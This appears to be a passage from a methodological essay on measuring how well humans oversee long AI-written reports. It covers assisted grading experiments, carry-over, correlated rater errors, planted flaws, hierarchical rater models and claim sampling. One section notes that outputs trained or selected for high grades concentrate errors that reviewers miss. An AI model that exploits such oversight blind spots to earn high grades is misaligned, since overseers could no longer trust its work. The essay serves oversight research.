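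Both randomised groups saw the AI's answer, so the trial didn't compare assistance with no assistance. The only unaided participants were a separate, non-randomised group of ten. They also averaged .73, but with a standard deviation of .12, compared with .04 and .06 in the two main groups. Two of them scored .90 and .88, higher than all 106 main participants, and two others scored .50 and .58.

This difference in spread may be more interesting than the averages. If people had equal ability and their successes on 48 questions were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about .06. The aided participants varied no more than that, so their scores give little basis for distinguishing good judges from bad ones. The unaided group varied about twice as much. Ten people are too few to be sure, but an assistant might make overseers more alike without changing their average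 accuracy, and comparing averages would not reveal this.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chat assistant outperformed both the assistant and unaided people. Their results cast doubt on the explanation of that success. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This strategy raises accuracy without requiring anyone to recognise a bad answer, and it will work less well as models come to know everything the overseers know.

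### Twenty-four reports and twelve overseers

To measure how assistance changes grades, we can use twelve overseers and 24 reports. Four different overseers grade each report, two with the assistant and two without. That makes 24 × 4 = 96 gradings, so each overseer grades eight reports, four with the assistant and four without.

One way to assign the reports is to number the twelve overseers like the hours on a clock. Overseers 1 and 2 grade the first report with the assistant, and 4 and 8 grade it without. Each assignment moves forward one hour for the next report, so 2 and 3 have the assistant and 5 and 9 don't. After twelve reports, each overseer has graded two with the assistant and two without. The next twelve reports follow the same rotation but start with 1 and 3 aided and 6 and 7 unaided. Every pair of overseers then shares at least two reports, so the design is well connected. The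 researcher should assign the numbers at random and mix the two sets of reports in the reading order.

Three experts grade all 24 reports, which adds 72 gradings. At two hours per report, the overseers need 192 hours (16 each) and the experts 144 hours (48 each), or 336 in total. The experts' grades can't depend on the arm, because both arms use the same reports. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, the conditions changed the work itself. Some runs in one condition ended with a written decision to withhold the results, so an evaluator who read that decision could tell which condition it came from.

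Every overseer and every report appears equally often in both arms, so overseer severity and report quality cancel out of the difference between the arms' average grades. With the variance components from the four-report example, the standard error of that difference is 0.24 points, so a two-point increase in leniency would be easy to detect. If the assistant's effect varied between overseers with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error when generalizing beyond these twelve overseers would be 0.37, and giving them more reports would not reduce it below 0.29.

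The design can also test whether assistance makes overseers more lenient towards bad reports than towards sound ones. If the first dozen reports contain serious errors and the second dozen are sound, each overseer grades two of each kind in each arm. The difference between the assistant's effects on the two kinds has a standard error of about 0.47 points, so we would probably detect only a difference of a point or more. Estimates for individual overseers are much less precise. With four reports in each arm and the experts' averages as the reference, one person's change in severity has a standard error of 0.94 points, so we can use the experiment to assess the assistant but not to decide which overseers should work without it.

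The main risk is carry-over. An overseer who has watched the assistant recalculate a total may start checking totals even when working without it. Suppose the assistant makes overseers two points more lenient, and half of that effect persists after they stop using it. Overseers who begin without the assistant show the full two-point difference, but those who begin with it show a difference of only one point, so the two groups average 1.5 points.

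Half of the overseers should therefore grade their four aided reports first, and the other half should grade their four unaided reports first. The researcher can then compare the two groups' unaided grades to look for carry-over. This comparison is between different people and has a standard error of at least 0.58 points, so it would often miss a one-point carry-over. A break of a few weeks between the two sets may reduce fatigue and the influence of habits that fade with time, but it won't make overseers forget a useful check.

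Carry-over disappears if each overseer serves in only one arm, as in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues. But then the difference between the arms includes the difference between the people in them. Random assignment prevents systematic bias, but with six overseers per arm, one arm could easily end up with the harsher people. The standard error rises from 0.24 to 0.53 points. Correcting for severity doesn't help, because the average difference in severity between the arms is the effect we want to measure, and we can't estimate $\omega_{jc}$ for an overseer seen in only one condition.

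Matching the two groups on a qualifying test may not be enough, because such tests may predict too little about later scoring. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, an additional ten percentage points of agreement with the official scores during qualification was associated with an improvement of less than 0.01 points in later scoring. All those raters had eventually qualified, so the test might predict more in an unselected group.

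The remaining solution is to recruit more overseers and assign each to only one arm. With eight reports each, it would take 60 of them to match the precision of twelve who serve in both arms, and grading would take 960 hours instead of 192. The extra time may still be worthwhile if overseers are likely to learn something lasting from the assistant. A less time-consuming compromise is to run the twelve-person design and publish the results from each overseer's first four reports separately, since carry-over can't have affected those.

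## Where the assumptions fail for long AI-written work

The design with twelve overseers and the models behind it assume that raters' errors are independent, that quality can be expressed as a single number, and that the experts' grades are correct. These simplifications are reasonable for a one-page essay with a clear rubric, but riskier for a report of several thousand words on a question that even experts find hard.

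### Errors that every rater makes

Averaging grades cancels only the errors that raters don't share. If they all miss the same invented citation, adding raters won't correct the grade, and the usual reliability coefficients won't reveal the error.

In the earlier example with four reports and three raters, the variance between reports was 2.89 and the residual variance was 1.33. Suppose 1.00 of the 2.89 is shared error that has nothing to do with quality, which leaves 1.89 for true quality. If $n$ raters grade every report, their severity doesn't affect the ranking, and the average grades have a variance of

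$$1.89 + 1.00 + \frac{1.33}{n}.$$

The generalizability coefficient counts the first two terms as signal, because nothing in the grades separates them:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{2.89}{2.89 + 1.33/n}.$$

To see how well the average grade tracks true quality, we need the correlation between the two. The only part they have in common is true quality, so their covariance is 1.89. The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

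$$r^2 = \frac{1.89^2}{1.89 \times (2.89 + 1.33/n)} = \frac{1.89}{2.89 + 1.33/n}.$$

As $n$ grows, $1.33/n$ shrinks towards 0. The coefficient approaches 1, but the squared correlation stops at 1.89 / 2.89 = .65.

| Raters | Generalizability coefficient | Squared correlation with true quality | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .68 | .45 | 1.5 |
| 3 | .87 | .57 | 1.2 |
| 10 | .96 | .63 | 1.1 |
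| 100 | .995 | .65 | 1.0 |

Grading more reports can sometimes reduce errors that adding more raters can't. If the raters overrate one report and underrate the next, these errors cancel when AI systems are compared over many reports. But if the raters overrate every report written in one system's polished style, the errors all raise that system's scores and don't cancel.

The 1.00 is invented, but the shared part is large for language models on much shorter tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at .39 on average, so by the formula used earlier for halo, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent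 to only 1 / .39, or 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Some of the models' answers to those 51 items may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

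*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder result, in which ten models comparing pairs of answers were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Two models that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of .36 to .39, compared with an average of .24 between different models. Using different models therefore makes errors less correlated, but not independent. Yang and colleagues also found that mixing model families was not enough when all the models had the same prompt.

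Raters can also share errors because they read the reports in the same order. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* allows a rater's grade for one report to depend on the report before it. If all the raters read a mediocre report right after a terrible one, they might all grade it too high. Giving each rater a different random order spreads this error across the reports and adds no grading work.

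### Planted flaws

To find the errors that all raters share, we need information beyond their grades. A researcher can plant flaws in a report, for example by changing a figure or reversing a conclusion, and count how many each rater finds.

Suppose four overseers read reports with 20 planted flaws, and each finds half. If their misses were independent, the chance that all four miss a particular flaw would be 1/16, so there would be about one flaw that all four miss. If all four miss the same six, they share a blind spot, and a fifth overseer with the same background would probably have it too.

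Some overseers should get versions without the flaws, because someone who objects to everything will find every flaw. *DEER* had the opposite problem when it tested an automatic checker that decides whether a report's sources support its claims. The sources supported 82 of 100 claims from real reports and failed to support only five, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored well. The paper therefore created false claims by negating true ones or changing their numbers. The checker was right about 88.5% of these but only 77.0% of the original claims, probably because it rejected many sound ones.

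Detection rates for planted flaws may overstate how often reviewers catch natural mistakes. A changed number often contradicts another passage, which makes it easier to find than a natural mistake. Researchers also plant only the flaws they can think of. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to make some mistakes that don't resemble human ones, so reviewers may not look for them. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, suggests having an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers while a separate team tries to find them with AI assistance. This would produce a wider range of flaws, but the detection rate would still apply only to the kinds of flaws the agent planted.

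### Many grades for few reports

In the earlier Rasch examples, $\theta$ was the quality of one report. A researcher who wants to compare AI systems may instead let $\theta$ stand for a system's ability and enter every grade for every report by that system. The model then treats each grade as separate evidence about the system. But if thirty raters grade the same report, their grades are evidence about only one sample of the system's work, which may happen to be unusually good.

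Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, solved this problem for school tests by inserting the quality of each answer between the student's ability and the grades. For AI systems, the student becomes the system and the answer becomes the report. The model has two stages:

$$\ln\frac{P(\xi_{si}=k)}{P(\xi_{si}=k-1)} = \theta_s - \beta_i - \tau_{ik},$$

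$$P(x_{sij}=k \mid \xi_{si}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(k-\xi_{si}-\phi_j)^2}{2\psi_j^2}\right).$$

In the first stage, the ability $\theta_s$ of system $s$ and the difficulty $\beta_i$ of question $i$ determine how good the report is likely to be. Its quality $\xi_{si}$ is the *ideal rating*, the grade that a perfectly consistent rater with no bias would give. In the second stage, rater $j$ grades the report. The number $\phi_j$ shifts the rater's grades and is negative for a severe rater, while $\psi_j$ measures how much the grades scatter.

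Patz and colleagues applied the model to a Florida mathematics test. In an analysis of three questions, Rater 16 had a shift of −0.25 and a scatter of 0.72. If an answer deserved a 3 on the scale from 0 to 4, this rater would give it a 3 52% of the time, a 2 about 32% and a 4 about 12%. Rater 38, with a shift of −0.02 and a scatter of 0.06, would almost always give it a 3.

We can see what the extra layer does to precision by supposing that one AI system wrote all four reports in the earlier example. If it writes $J$ reports and $R$ raters grade each, the error variance of its average grade, leaving out severity, is

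$$\frac{2.89}{J} + \frac{1.33}{JR}, \qquad \text{not} \qquad \frac{2.89 + 1.33}{JR}.$$

The second formula treats all the grades as independent, as the plain Rasch model does in its own units.

| Reports | Raters per report | Total grades | Standard error if grades were independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 30 | 120 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
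| 40 | 3 | 120 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

If thirty raters grade each of four reports, the uncertainty in the system's average appears to be about 0.2 points but is actually more than four times as large. Grading twelve reports with one rater each gives a better estimate from a tenth as many grades.

In a simulation by Patz and colleagues with five questions and three raters, the 95% interval for the median student ran from −1.36 to −0.10 under the plain model and from −2.03 to 0.15 under the hierarchical model. For the best and worst students, only the hierarchical model's intervals contained the true ability. The hierarchical model had an advantage because it was used to generate the data.

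The Florida grades are a fairer illustration. With two ratings per answer, the average width of the hierarchical model's interval for five example pupils fell from 2.47 with three questions to 1.71 with eleven. Six ratings per answer reduced it only to 1.69. For two of the five pupils, the additional ratings widened the interval (from 1.26 to 1.50 and from 1.49 to 1.51), perhaps because the new raters disagreed with the first two.

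A researcher with a few dozen reports may not have enough data for the full model, but can average the grades for each report and calculate the standard error from those averages. In the example, the four averages are 2, 3, 5 and 6. Their standard deviation is 1.83, which divided by the square root of 4 gives a standard error of 0.91, as in the table. Using averaged grades in a standard Rasch-type model is less safe. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021), in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation*, explain that the half-grades added by averaging make the scores look more informative than they are.

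None of these methods removes errors that the raters share. The hierarchical model infers the ideal rating from the raters' own grades, so Patz and colleagues describe that rating as essentially a consensus.

### One fatal error among good grades

A single number for quality lets strengths make up for weaknesses. When the same raters grade reports on the same criteria, the Rasch model gives equal estimates of quality to reports with equal totals. On a scale of 1 to 4, a report with grades of 4, 4, 4 and 1 therefore gets the same estimate as one with 4, 3, 3 and 3, even if the 1 is for a false premise that ruins the conclusion.

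Long rubrics have the same weakness. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has between 20 and 43 criteria for each of 101 research questions, with weights from −5 to +5. The score is the sum of the weights earned, divided by the sum of the positive weights. The strongest penalties are for severe errors, such as one that "completely invalidates" the reasoning.

Suppose the positive weights for a question add up to 80. A report that meets every positive criterion but contains such an error loses 5 points and scores 75 / 80, or 94%. A sound report that misses four useful details worth 3 points each scores 68 / 80, or 85%. Sharma and colleagues warn that a report scoring 60% can have dangerous gaps or just lack polish, and they mark which criteria are mandatory.

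Averages can hide differences between AI systems. In *DEER*, GPT-5.2 without web search averaged 5.89 out of 10 over seven dimensions, and a research system called WebThinker averaged 5.98. But GPT-5.2 scored 6.21 for analysis and 2.11 for the integrity of its information, while WebThinker scored 4.74 and 6.09.

One solution is to publish the separate scores and use separate questions, left out of the average, to ask about fatal errors. False alarms then do more harm. With 20 such questions and a 2% chance of a false alarm on each, a sound report would fail at least one 33% of the time, so a second rater should check every reported fatal error against the passage where it occurs.

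A Rasch analysis can also flag reports that need another look. On the earlier four-grade scale, a report of quality 3 has only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of getting the lowest grade from an average rater on an average criterion, so the analysis would flag that grade as unexpected. But it can flag a report for an error only if a rater noticed the error and lowered the grade.

*Accounting for Rater Effects With the Hierarchical Rater Model Framework* (Nieto and Casabianca, 2019) extends the hierarchical model to estimate several abilities at once. The extension needs more data, and someone still has to decide that excellent prose can't make up for a false premise.

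### Reports that nobody checks in full

Every method described so far treats a grade as a judgement of the whole report. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, reports from three research systems averaged about 1,800, 6,300 and 7,500 words, and the longest report had 18,824 words.

*DEER* counted 728 claims in two randomly chosen reports, an average of 364 per report. Its experts took an average of 1.5 hours to grade a report. In that time, an expert who only checked claims would have about 15 seconds for each. The experts only had to give an overall grade, so they may not have tried to check every claim.

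If raters all read the same part of a long work and skip the rest, they all miss the same errors. Suppose 10 of 364 claims are false and scattered at random, and each rater checks 20 claims. One rater has a 56% chance of finding no false claim. If four raters each check a different random selection, the chance that all of them find nothing falls to about 10%. If all four check the first 20 claims, that chance remains 56%.

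The researcher can therefore give each rater a random list of claims to check in addition to the normal reading. Raters can agree well on such specific questions. In *DEER*, two people independently judged whether sources supported 100 claims and reached a kappa of .80. The list should include sentences without a citation, because only 62.5% of the checkable claims had their own citation and the rest relied on a source cited elsewhere in the report.

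Checking a random sample of claims is a good way to estimate how many are false, but a poor way to find a single fatal mistake. If ten of the 364 claims are false, a rater would have to check more than 90 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, checking that many finds it about a quarter of the time. Source checks also don't show whether the argument follows from the facts, so someone still has to read the whole report.

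### Reports chosen because they score well

Severity corrections assume that the reports used to measure a rater resemble the ones the rater will grade later. This assumption can fail if someone has selected an AI system's outputs for high grades, or trained the system to earn them. A report can get a high grade because it is good or because raters overlook its flaws, and selection favours both. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. Raters who are accurate on ordinary reports may therefore be too lenient on reports produced this way.

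The best check is to draw the anchor reports at random from the outputs that overseers will grade, and to replace them when the AI system changes. Experts must grade the new anchor reports each time, and this check can't reveal flaws that the experts also miss.

### When experts disagree, or agree and are wrong

Averaging several experts' scores reduces the effect of disagreement but doesn't correct a mistaken consensus. Bowkis and colleagues discuss both problems in research on AI safety. They call a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. A task is *hard to supervise* if human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

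Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in. A panel of physicists in 1880 might have agreed closely on a low grade for a report that denied its existence. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science often corrects such mistakes over time, especially where theories are easy to test, but an oversight experiment has to use the experts' grades before that happens.

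Experts show moderate to good agreement when grading AI-written reports. In *DEER*, two experts independently graded each of 45 reports on 15 questions. They put pairs of reports on the same question in the same order 79% of the time, and their grades correlated at .81. The correlation is imprecise because it is averaged over the 15 questions, with only three reports for each. Five language models agreed with the order based on the two experts' average grades 84% of the time. That average is less noisy than one expert's grade, so the higher figure doesn't show that the models were better judges than an expert.

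A more detailed rubric did not improve the models' grades by itself. Their average correlation with the experts' grades was .63 when the models gave a simple overall grade and .64 when they used the 101-item rubric. The correlation rose to .73 when the models also received an expert's notes on what a good report on that question should contain. The notes can improve automatic grading, but in an oversight experiment they would give the overseers the experts' knowledge.

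Sharma and colleagues compared model graders with nine human experts on individual criteria. They measured agreement with the macro F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each verdict and averages over the verdicts. The score was .72 to .76 for yes-or-no verdicts but only .53 to .57 when graders could also choose "partially satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, but some of the drop is expected because random guessing among equally common verdicts would score about .50 with two options and .33 with three.

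Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by one to three percentage points with yes-or-no verdicts and by about three points with three possible verdicts. Having a language model expand the wording lowered agreement by about 20 points with yes-or-no verdicts and by 15 to 19 points with three. The people who wrote the criteria had strong scientific or technical backgrounds but were not specialists in each topic, so their criteria may miss errors that only a specialist would recognise.

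The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question. Its rubrics can be reused for new reports on the same questions, whereas an expert's grade applies to only one report. The 90 expert grades for *DEER* took about 135 hours. If one expert had graded all 45 reports and a second had graded a random 15 of them, the total would have been about 90 hours. The 15 reports graded twice would still allow an estimate of how much experts disagree, though a less precise one, and the other 30 would depend on a single opinion.

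Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of more trustworthy answers. One is the sandwiching design, which provides a sound reference only by leaving out the tasks on which experts fail. The other is completed research whose results appeared after the AI system's training data ends. Overseers who don't know the result of such a study and can't look it up could judge a report that predicts it, and the researchers could then compare their judgements with the actual result. A prediction can be right or wrong by chance, however careful the report is, so this method needs many reports and can't reliably grade any one of them.
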